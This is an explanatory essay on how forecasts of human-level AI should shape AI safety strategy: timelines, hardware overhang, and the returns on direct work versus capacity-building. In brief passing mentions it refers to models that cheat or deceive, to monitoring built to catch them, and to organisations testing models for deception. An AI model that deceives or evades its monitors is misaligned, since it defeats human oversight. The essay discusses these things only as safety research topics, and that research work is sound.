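# How the expected date of human-level AI should change AI safety strategy

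## What do AI timelines, capacity-building and hardware overhang mean?

AI safety is the effort to make sure that AI systems, above all ones more capable than people, do what their makers and users intend and do not cause a catastrophe. Anyone who gives time or money to AI safety has to decide whether to aim for results now or later. A researcher can study today's models this year, or spend the year teaching students who will study later ones. A foundation can pay for experiments now, found an institute, or keep the money invested and spend a larger sum in 2035. The slower options can do more good, but students who finish their doctorates in 2031 will be too late if the systems they meant to make safe arrived in 2029. The choice therefore depends on when such systems are expected to arrive, and that forecast depends on how they are defined.

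### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. A single AGI could keep a company's accounts, write its software and answer its legal letters. Definitions differ on how capable an AI must be to qualify. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It reserves "superintelligence" for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on one problem.

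Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly the first of those levels to far above it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, a slow one years. An example of a fast one comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in 2025. As Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, describe their own scenario, AI gets from automating all coding to superintelligence in the course of a single year. (That clock starts a little before AGI. Usage varies on this, and older writing mostly starts it at AGI itself.)

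AI timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level, and they are best given as a probability distribution over dates. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought, shows why, using a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known as a leading voice for early dates. Kokotajlo's distribution at that time for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" peaked in 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median was 2030, and more than a tenth of the probability lay after 2050. Either 2028 or 2030 would have been an honest answer to the question "when?", but a listener given only one of those dates would not have learned that Kokotajlo thought a wait of 25 years quite possible.

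Two further terms, compute and algorithmic progress, describe what drives AI progress. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI. It depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run, so a thousand chips running for ten days supply as much as ten thousand of the same chips running for one. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, which lets the same compute produce a more capable AI. The usual example is AlexNet, an image-recognition program that set a record in 2012. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute needed to match its score has since fallen about threefold a year. They estimate that compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year and spending on compute about 2.5 times. Multiplying the three gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines the growth in compute with the improvement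 in methods. The figure is rough, and a newer estimate of algorithmic gains, sixfold a year instead of threefold, would double it.

The total matters less for strategy than the fact that it has separate parts. Chip production and research advance at different rates, and one can continue while the other stalls or is held back.

Direct work is work on the safety problem itself, such as testing whether a monitoring system catches a model that cheats, or drafting a rule on how companies must report accidents. Capacity-building increases the amount of direct work that can be done later, for example by training researchers, founding organisations, gaining influence or saving money. Ord recalls that about ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was then trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their help.

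Both direct work and capacity-building can pay off quickly or slowly. Ord's list of activities that pay off only after some years includes doctorates, movement-building and careers in government, but also foundational research, which is direct work. By contrast, a weekend course for engineers who start safety jobs the next month builds capacity quickly.

### Two kinds of spare hardware

Some people worry about a "hardware overhang" (also called a "compute overhang"). *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines this as a situation in which plenty of chips already exist when someone first writes the software for powerful AI, so their owners can immediately switch them to running it.

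As an invented example, suppose the first AGI needs a thousand chips to work at a human pace, and the world's data centres hold ten million suitable chips. Ten thousand AGIs could then be at work soon after the first one. If each needed five million chips, only two could run. Human experts can't multiply this quickly, because each one takes decades to raise and train. Genewein and colleagues point out that operators can copy an AI together with everything it has learned, and can start and stop the copies as they please. AI Impacts describes the alternative, in which the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive. Powerful AIs would then be rare for a time, and people would presumably have some chance to study a few of them before having to live with many.

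Hardware overhang can also mean spare hardware for training a stronger AI, rather than for running copies of a finished one. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A lab that uses a tenth of its chips for its biggest run has an overhang, since it could start a run ten times as large next month. A lab also has one if it has obeyed a cap on training for three years while its stock of chips kept growing.

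One kind of overhang can exist without the other. A lab might use every chip it can obtain for one training run, leaving no room for a larger run, and produce a model that needs so little compute to run that the lab can run a great many copies. It would then have an overhang for copies but none for training. The danger of an overhang for copies is that the number of AIs jumps after AGI exists, while the danger of an overhang for training is that the capability of the best AI jumps, which can happen well before AGI. An argument about one kind therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other, though both support the claim that AI which arrives late may arrive suddenly.

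*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses "hardware overhang" to mean an abundance of cheap, powerful hardware for both training and running AI. The danger it describes is less the speed of the jump in AI capability than the number of people who could cause it. While superintelligence requires an enormous budget, only a few companies or nations can try to build it. As hardware gets cheaper, smaller and poorer teams can try too, and in the worst case, so can anyone with a personal computer.

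The post on LessWrong recommends dropping the phrase "hardware overhang" or defining it at each use, because it has so many meanings. When the writer asked some friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The writer thinks this definition is useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods, so how much is enough depends on the methods people have. One commenter partly disagreed, writing that it still seems worth asking how likely it is that researchers are one or a few findable insights away from building AGI with much less compute than today's largest runs use. If they are, an overhang already exists, but nobody can measure it because its size depends on ideas no one has had yet.

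### Planning around a date, and trying to move it

A student choosing a thesis topic cannot change when AGI arrives and has to decide what to do given the odds of different arrival dates. A government considering a limit on training runs might be able to delay AGI, so it has to ask whether a later date would be better and whether the limit itself would do harm.

People often confuse these two questions because "more time would help" seems to answer both, though it settles neither. Someone can believe that safety researchers would achieve far more with an extra ten years and still oppose a pause, because ten years gained by pausing are different from ten years that pass because AGI turned out to be hard. If AGI is hard, labs presumably use all the compute they can afford throughout. After a pause, they may have unused chips and a good idea of how to use them. *Risk Ceilings and Development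 Deadlines* (2026) models this possibility with a lab whose compute keeps growing while it waits, which lets it catch up afterwards.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowing, followed by an international agreement. Their forecast explicitly assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the 2027 date is conditional, and readers who expect governments to slow development would have reason to expect a later one.

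Ord also answers the questions separately. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview published by 80,000 Hours (2026), he advises the safety community to plan by spreading its work over early and late dates. He also favours a moratorium on superintelligence that lasts until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. That is a proposal to change the date, and unlike the planning advice, it risks letting compute accumulate in the meantime or leaving many developers just below the threshold, ready to race.

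### Forecasts in late 2026

Most prominent AI timelines are now short, but they are for different milestones. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). His "full AGI" would also be capable of exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories or symphonies, and he thinks it would come three to six years after minimal AGI.

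Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and others, expects AGI within two to three years of October 2026, so in about 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year his figure was three to five years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, which reports on a *Wall Street Journal* profile. Hassabis probably has the earlier date if both founders are held to the same threshold, although he at first appears more cautious than Legg. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he proposes to test for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. That is close to Legg's full AGI, which is unlikely before 2030 given the spacing Legg himself expects between milestones.

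Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

Ord's distribution is much later and wider. In March 2026 he put the median at 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, and he gave the same figures in the July interview. His threshold is "transformative AI", loosely an AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were bad and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Some of the difference between his forecast and Legg's comes from this higher threshold rather than a different view of the technology, because an AI could do most people's ordinary cognitive tasks for several years before the pace of science doubled.

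*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a still later forecast from AI experts surveyed in April and May. Its strict threshold is a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Both years leave out the futures in which it does not happen this century, so the date by which the overall chance reaches 50% is later.

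Recent experience counts somewhat against the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. The Institute's own survey provides a small example. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to around 75%. Misjudging progress over 18 months is also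 weak evidence about how many obstacles remain after that.

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed as forecasts have changed, as former OpenAI board member Helen Toner points out in Toner (2025), *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with short timelines typically expected AGI in 10 to 20 years and argued that preparation should start at once because it might take that long. People with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next 30 years, or perhaps even this century, and thought it was too early to work on controlling it. Now "short" means a few years, and many people considered to have long timelines expect AGI in 10 or 20 years. Ord's example of someone with long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote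 work is 2045.

The shift is not universal, as the expert panel's estimate of 2050 shows, but it changes how to read older strategy advice. When an essay from 2014 recommends building up the field "if timelines are long", "long" means enough time for a student to train, become a professor and train students in turn. Ten years is enough only for a doctorate and the first part of a career.

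## Which kinds of safety work gain from more time, and which lose?

An hour of safety work can be worth far more in one year than in another. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) gives one reason to do work late and four reasons to do some kinds of work early. (An existential risk is one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and AI is Ord's main example.) How much each reason matters depends on how far off the danger is.

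### Ord's argument

The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Ord calls this nearsightedness. A researcher who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safe might learn afterwards that some other risk was more urgent, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that the world needed regulation more than research. Her work could be excellent and still mostly wasted. If nearsightedness were the only consideration, an hour of work against a threat would be worth more the later it was done.

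Developments since 2014 offer some evidence of how hard it was then to foresee the course of AI. Ord points out in his 2026 essay for Forethought that nine years earlier there were no large language models, nor any transformers, the design behind them. Anyone who fitted safety methods closely to the leading systems of 2014 was therefore working on designs that have since been replaced. More general ideas have a mixed record. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz found it amazing how well safety theorists had anticipated deceptive behaviour in AI without real systems to study. His guest Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research training programme MATS, pointed out that language models, contrary to expectations, understand human values rather well.

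Some work is nevertheless more valuable when done early. One kind is what Ord calls course setting, and he counts his own essay as an example. If a movement is training the wrong kind of specialists, the sooner it finds out, the less effort it wastes. Another kind is self-improvement, by which Ord means anything that lastingly raises what a person or organisation can do and takes few resources to maintain, such as a degree, political influence or a lower risk that the organisation collapses. Someone who is going to take a degree anyway should take it at 20 rather than at 50, because she will have thirty more years to use it.

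Growth is work that increases how much work can be done later. Saving money is the simplest case. Ord calls movement-building a "very important example" because recruits can recruit others. He thinks a movement can grow by more than 10% a year until it has reached most of the people who are easily interested, after which it levels off. He also warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its core values or fall apart.

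Serial depth, the number of steps that must be done in order, also favours an early start. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are, and some research may be like that. Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others, because the business examples he knew needed a head start of a couple of years at most. Kidd gives a newer reason for doubt, which is that AI systems might compress decades of technical work into a short period if they can do safety research quickly and in great numbers. He argues that human work on long projects could still help, because the better people understand a project beforehand, the easier it will be to hand over to AI.

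### Why the horizon matters so much

Ord advised building general resources first and leaving most specialist research for later decades. He based this on a forecast drawn from a then-recent survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among respondents in a "top 100" of AI researchers. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI lay some 25 to 35 years ahead. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. If both figures use the same scale, an hour spent on growth in 2014 was worth more than a hundred times as much as an hour of specific research. Both figures are Ord's informed guesses and have no data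 behind them.

The payoffs Ord guessed at shrink quickly as the horizon shortens. He wrote that an early hour of movement-building could well yield a hundred hours later on. To grow a hundredfold in 25 to 35 years, a movement has to grow by roughly 14 to 20% a year, which is within the range he thought possible. At those rates, one hour becomes only two to two and a half hours after five years. Nearsightedness also becomes less of a problem. A researcher who expects AGI in 2029 can experiment on models that probably resemble it, so specific research loses much less by being done now.

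Ord made exceptions for some early research, even with decades to go. Such research may show whether a risk is credible and which part of it deserves attention, and it may give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. He also thought it helps with recruiting and fundraising, because a movement that deals only in abstractions for years would be extremely hard to sustain. In each case, the research's effect on the field's direction or size justifies it, even without a useful technical result. So direct work can also build capacity, and a paper that solves nothing but persuades fifty machine-learning students to change subject may do more to grow the field than anything else that year.

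Ord expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from movement-building, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work. People who expect AGI around 2030 have to fit that whole sequence into 16 years, and should already be in its last stage. In 2026 the editors of the Effective Altruism Forum brought back Ord's essay and asked readers whether the movement had divided its effort well since he wrote it. One reader thought the movement still had too little talent and power for the problems it faces, and had several times drained people and money from things that were growing well. That is one person's impression, but shorter forecasts do not show that the earlier investment in growing the movement was a mistake.

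### A break-even example

Training new safety researchers takes time to produce a net gain in research. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an experienced researcher gives up one year of research to teach. At the end of that year, two people who would otherwise have done something else begin safety research, each as productive as the teacher. Together they make up the lost year of work in six months, so the total amount of research breaks even 1.5 years after the teaching began.

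Now suppose that only a fifth of their work is additional, meaning that the other four fifths would have happened anyway. Perhaps both would probably have found their own way into the field, or other people would have filled their posts. The pair then add 0.4 person-years per year and need 2.5 years to make up the loss, so the teaching repays itself after 3.5 years. In general:

break-even time = delay before recruits start + cost ÷ (number of recruits × additional share of their work)

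The table extends the example to different arrival dates for AGI and adds a version with pupils so young that they need eight years before they can start. The last four columns show how many extra person-years of research the one person-year of teaching produces by the time AGI arrives.

| Two recruits who start after | Additional share | Repaid after | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 10 years | AGI in 30 years |
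|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | all | 1.5 years | 4 | 8 | 18 | 58 |
| 1 year | a fifth | 3.5 years | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| 8 years | all | 8.5 years | 0 | 0 | 4 | 44 |
| 8 years | a fifth | 10.5 years | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 8.8 |

With 30 years to go, even the pessimistic versions return roughly ten times the person-years invested, matching Ord's figure. With three years to go, teaching the quick starters is worthwhile if all their work is additional, but a slight net loss if only a fifth of it is. This simplified example values all person-years equally, assumes beginners match their teacher, and ignores whatever good the recruits would have done elsewhere.

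The return also depends on how the work fails to be additional. If the two recruits would have joined anyway six months later, the teaching gains half a year of work from each. Together, that equals the year spent teaching, and extra time won't improve the return.

### How quickly do recruits become useful?

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) makes a similar calculation over a lifetime. Asya Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, on a team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to increase the number of people working on global catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. She argues that you nearly double your lifetime impact if you permanently bring an equally talented friend into the field in the time it would take you to do a little direct work. The argument fails if careers are too haphazard to influence,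 and her main evidence that they can be influenced comes from two surveys.

Open Philanthropy ran one of these surveys between September and November 2020. About 200 people took part by invitation, most of them involved or interested in work on humanity's long-term future. The other survey, in 2023, had 329 respondents, including staff of AI labs and safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. These respondents listed, without prompting, the four things that had most influenced their career paths. Some wrote "my partner" or "inherent curiosity", but 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups appeared on 25% of the lists, the careers advisers 80,000 Hours on 20%, and conferences of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, on 12%.

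The 60% is probably too high. Bergal herself warns that the team found some respondents through the very organisations it was assessing, that respondents may have had those organisations in mind because their funder was asking, and that the answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022. Open Philanthropy expected that its earlier survey had missed many people doing valuable work. Better sampling of the field would not fix another problem with both surveys, which is that people who went to the same university groups and then became accountants were unlikely to be invited. Without them, nobody can work out what share of attendees the groups win over, or at what cost. The surveys also measured influence but not how quickly it took effect, which is what matters to anyone with a short horizon.

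The career stories that Bergal collected are more helpful for judging how quickly people can move into safety work, although she chose them by hand. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He began safety research in 2022, took part in MATS in early 2023 and within months had founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Max Nadeau, while a student, met someone at a small retreat who offered him a job teaching at a machine-learning boot camp, with three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to spend three days in California but stayed for six weeks, then went on to an internship at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Hobbhahn took seven years to go from first interest to research, but both men moved very quickly once they had the skills and had met the right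 people.

A reader asked Bergal whether short timelines should shift people from capacity-building to direct work. She replied that they count somewhat against work with much younger people, such as high-school students, but that most other capacity-building would look very good even on very short timelines. Her reason was that she has often seen people, even university students, do useful work less than a year after getting involved. Another reader added that some high-school students are just as quick. Bergal gives no figures, and her job is to fund such programmes, but records from MATS broadly support her.

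MATS pairs aspiring safety researchers with established mentors. In 2024 the main programme lasted ten weeks, and some participants stayed on for a four-month extension. About five months after the extension ended in July 2024, MATS surveyed its 36 participants, and 18 replied. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job. The survey took place about eleven months after the main programme began. Participants also publish quickly. When MATS surveyed former participants in the third quarter of 2025, 22 of the 30 respondents from the previous winter's programme and its extension had already published something, compared with 12 of the 33 from the summer programme that followed. MATS treats these answers as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

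However, these people had already done the slow part of their training at university. Kidd's 2023 post *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* describes the median participant as a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only a tenth of participants as undergraduates. A programme like this can turn an able physicist into a safety researcher within a year, but only if there are already able physicists to recruit.

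At the other extreme, Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, imagined a new local group whose full effect takes nineteen years. The group spends two years developing good activities, two expanding and five running at full size, then its members take five years to become capable researchers and do five years of research. One commenter objected that many leading safety researchers seemed to do good work almost at once, or after a year or so. Leong's estimate is compatible with the MATS figures, because it covers the time until a new group has had its full effect, while they measure how soon an established programme gets its first results. Someone deciding in 2026 whether to found a group or expand one that already works should expect very different delays.

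It is harder to tell how much of the recruits' work is additional. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" could mean almost any probability, so the true share might be well above the fifth in the example or close to it.

The job market is a reason to lean towards the lower figure. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people who lead or recruit for its organisations. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready for the next stage. Yet posts stay empty for months, and one senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months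 for a single job. When 20 good candidates already compete for a post, training one more adds much less research than adding someone who can start an organisation and hire the others. Bergal wants more of these founders, and thinks many recent hires at large safety organisations would do more good by founding or helping to build capacity-building organisations. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed that those able to do so should strongly consider it, but did not know how many there were.

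### Do these programmes speed up AI?

People who learn to do safety research also learn much of what AI companies need to make AI more powerful. One commenter on Bergal's post worried that capacity-building therefore makes human-level AI arrive sooner. If so, it also leaves less time for capacity-building to produce results.

Kidd answered this objection for MATS in 2023. He argued that most participants were heading for machine learning careers anyway, that the application process favours people who worry about catastrophe, and that the programme deliberately pays much less than an industry internship. He also estimated that one more safety researcher is worth five to ten more capabilities researchers, because safety has more easy problems left and much capabilities work has little to do with AGI.

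A rough calculation shows where a figure like that could come from. Suppose that 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and that progress towards AGI is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers. These are round numbers that another commenter made up. One more capabilities researcher, working for ten years, brings AGI closer by a ten-thousandth of ten years, or about nine hours. Each of the 1,000 safety researchers then has nine fewer hours before AGI, which adds up to about one person-year. One more safety researcher adds ten person-years over the same decade, so it would take ten recruits to capabilities to cancel one recruit to safety.

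The calculation probably overstates the harm in one way, because progress also depends on compute, which a new employee does not add. But it also understates the harm, because legislators and everyone else preparing for AGI lose the nine hours too.

In the 2024 survey, only one of the 72 alumni who responded (1.4%) had gone into capabilities. MATS had first published 7%, then removed people who were outside the survey's scope or had replied late, and noted that including two of the late replies would give 4.1%. In a later comment under Bergal's post, someone writing on behalf of MATS said that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. That puts about 11% of the two groups in capabilities, far more than the 2024 survey suggested but still far below the share at which the harm would outweigh the benefit in the calculation above. However, another commenter argued that much alignment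 work makes today's models more useful without solving alignment for much more capable ones. If so, some jobs counted as safety also speed up AI.

Averages are also a poor guide to rare people with enormous influence. One critic pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to get people to take AI risk seriously, and that capacity-building has probably been strongly harmful so far if they are counted. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for the labs must also credit it with the whole field now working on AI risk. Without the movement, she thinks, the world would have faced the same risks with less awareness of them and little extra time. She also expects any such effect to be much smaller in future, because AI now attracts vast interest and money for other reasons.

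Her point about the future is stronger than her point about the past. Nobody can observe the world without the movement, and another participant, who shared much of her reasoning, still found it "pretty plausible" that the movement's overall effect had been negative. But a training course in 2026 can hardly draw the world's attention to AI the way an argument about superintelligence might have in 2010. The same participant thought that some capacity-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test is whether it leads people into jobs that reward them for building more powerful AI or into positions where they help others understand what is happening.

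### What is worth doing when time is short

Short research programmes for people who already have the technical skills lose the least value if human-level AI arrives soon. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, written in early 2025 after a workshop for group organisers, advises groups to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. It recommends running selective courses and steering technically able students who would need longer towards governance. It also advises organisers not to give up good research of their own to run a group. One reader thought it favoured graduate students too heavily, because newcomers have often produced some of the best safety work.

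Even quick training may come too late for new researchers, because AI could surpass them at research before AGI arrives. One commenter on Bergal's post, who expects AI that outperforms top human experts in 2028, guessed that half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If AI overtakes human researchers before the middle of 2028, a research course that starts now and takes 1.5 years to break even will not do so in time, at least if its graduates only do what an AI can do better. Others replied that most of the field's influence comes from helping people understand and respond to the situation, not from research. The commenter agreed that the worry applies much less to policy and communications. A short timeline therefore favours teaching people to advise officials or explain evidence to the public over training more junior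 researchers.

If human-level AI arrives in five years, outreach to schoolchildren will mostly produce results too late. A fifteen-year-old who goes to university and takes a doctorate will start work in about 2037. An exceptional teenager may be useful within a year, but that doesn't justify a programme that teaches hundreds. Starting a university group is doubtful too, though keeping an existing one going takes few resources. The value of a long institutional career depends on where a person enters. A graduate who joins a ministry hoping to run a department in fifteen years will have little say over AI that arrives in five, while an experienced official who moves to an AI post can have influence within months.

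Longer timelines also change the advice on how fast the safety field should grow. Kidd wrote in 2023 that MATS was trying to get as many people as was prudent working on safety in parallel. Kidd added that slower, more careful research would make sense if timelines were longer, because rapid growth carries risks. Doctorates, new academic fields and careers in government also regain their value with longer timelines. Ord, whose median estimate is 2038, guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI comes first.

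## Should safety work aim at AI arriving soon or late?

Even a researcher who could be doing useful work by next month has to decide which arrival date to prepare for. Better monitoring of today's language models will help most if AGI arrives soon and resembles them. If it arrives in the 2040s, perhaps from a Chinese company and built in some other way, general theory or a strong safety community in China might help more. Preparing for the less likely date can be the better choice if the researcher could do much more good in that case. For example, early AGI is worth preparing for even at a one-in-five chance if she could do ten times as much good in that case as she could if AGI came late.

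The value of preparing for AI to arrive at a given date is the probability of that date multiplied by leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives then. Forecasters have spent years estimating the probability, but leverage gets less attention. It depends largely on how many other people will work on AI safety before AI arrives.

### Returns on a problem of unknown difficulty

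Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, offers two small models for comparing work aimed at early AI with work aimed at late AI. Both assume that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even roughly. It might take a hundred person-years, or a thousand, or a hundred thousand. One way to express such ignorance is to treat every doubling as equally likely to contain the answer, so that the problem is as likely to need between 1,000 and 2,000 person-years as between 10,000 and 20,000. Each doubling of total effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success:

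chance of success = constant + k × ln(x)

Here x is all the relevant work anyone does before the deadline, and k depends on how wide the range of possible difficulties is. The slope of this curve is k/x, so an extra unit of work adds less to the chance of success when the total is larger. If each doubling of x adds ten percentage points to that chance, k is about 0.144. One more person-year then adds about 1 in 7,000 if the field will have done 1,000 person-years by the deadline, but only 1 in 70,000 if it will have done 10,000.

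In a series of posts on setting research priorities, Cotton-Barratt also defends the logarithm as a rule that should often hold approximately, but it can't hold everywhere. A post from the Global Priorities Project, where Cotton-Barratt also worked, considers a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable, repetitive part that takes 1,000 units of work. Nobody can finish the task with less, so the first 999 units don't raise the chance of success. If AI safety has a large fixed part like this and AGI arrives before anyone can complete it, extra work on the early case is wasted, even if few people are doing it.

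Some problems don't have diminishing returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of trash in a backyard, where each extra dollar removes about as much as the one before. In a similar safety task, such as checking a long list of programs one by one, the value of one more person's work hardly depends on how many others are helping, until the list runs out. Logarithmic returns fit open research questions better. Cotton-Barratt warns that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the models' conclusions.

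### If today's work leaves later work unchanged

Cotton-Barratt counts roughly human-level AI as "soon" if it arrives within 20 years, which in 2015 meant by 2035, and as "later" if it arrives in the 50 years after that. The simpler of the two models assumes that extra work today has no effect on how much work other people do. The value of an extra unit is then the probability of the scenario, times the relevance of today's work to it, divided by the total effort it will receive. Dividing the value for early AI by the value for late AI gives

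value of soon-work ÷ value of later-work = (p<sub>soon</sub> ÷ p<sub>later</sub>) × (n<sub>soon</sub> ÷ n<sub>later</sub>) × (r<sub>later</sub> ÷ r<sub>soon</sub>)

where p is the probability, n the relevance and r the total effort before the deadline. The constant k cancels out if the two problems are about equally uncertain. Even if the difficulty of one might span six orders of magnitude and that of the other only three, the result changes by no more than a factor of two.

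Nearsightedness affects relevance, because people can better see what will help against a nearby danger. Cotton-Barratt filled in the numbers with guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Guesses | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of work done now, soon ÷ later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort before the deadline, later ÷ soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
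| Effort up to 2015, later ÷ soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. An extra hour aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as an hour aimed at late AI, although early AI was less than a quarter as likely. Most of the advantage comes from the factor of ten. If AI takes fifty years, several generations of researchers in a richer world will have worked on its safety, so one more hour in 2015 adds little to the total.

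The factor r, the amount of work late AI will receive relative to early AI, is easy to overestimate. It should be estimated from the average of 1/r, because an extra hour is most valuable in futures where few other people work on the problem. Suppose r is equally likely to be 2 or 50. Its average is 26, but the average of 1/r is 0.26, so the formula should use 1/0.26, or slightly under 4. A modest chance that the safety field stagnates for decades therefore makes work on late AI a good deal more valuable.

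### If work attracts more work

In the other model, extra work today leads to extra work later. Suppose a field has done 100 person-years of work so far, and its total will reach 1,000 by 2035 and 100,000 by 2055. Someone adds one person-year now, and it leads to further work at the same rate as the rest of the field's work. By 2035 it has grown to ten person-years, and by 2055 to a thousand. At both dates, the field has done 1% more work than it would have without the addition. With logarithmic returns, 1% more work adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is large or small, so the value of the added person-year doesn't depend on the deadline.

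The size of that percentage depends on how much work people have already done. One person-year is 1% of a hundred but only a third of a percent of three hundred. The formula becomes

value of soon-work ÷ value of later-work = (p<sub>soon</sub> ÷ p<sub>later</sub>) × (h<sub>later</sub> ÷ h<sub>soon</sub>)

where h is the effort up to now. The median guess was that people had done three times as much on late AI as on early AI, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on late AI was therefore about one and a half times as valuable.

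The models give different results because they are built on opposite assumptions about whether the contribution of an extra hour of work grows with the field. In the direct-work model it remains one hour, so it matters less as the field grows. In the growth model it grows in proportion to the field and keeps its share of the total. Real projects lie between these extremes. A technical result that few people build on is close to the direct-work model, while a training programme whose graduates train others is close to the growth model. Cotton-Barratt therefore concludes that work on late AI is useful mainly for attracting attention and more work, and should have that as a main aim.

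The growth model also differs in omitting relevance, perhaps because a project can draw people into a field without being directly useful. Including the median relevance factor of 1.5 would make its result 0.99, or almost even.

Cotton-Barratt considers the growth model's assumptions unrealistic in ways that favour work aimed at late AI. The model assumes that the field keeps growing exponentially until the deadline, however distant, and that this growth comes mostly from earlier work in the field. The second assumption looks less plausible in 2026 than it did in 2015. Products such as ChatGPT have drawn the attention of many people who had never heard of the safety movement, and they would presumably have noticed AI whether or not one more person had worked on its safety in 2015.

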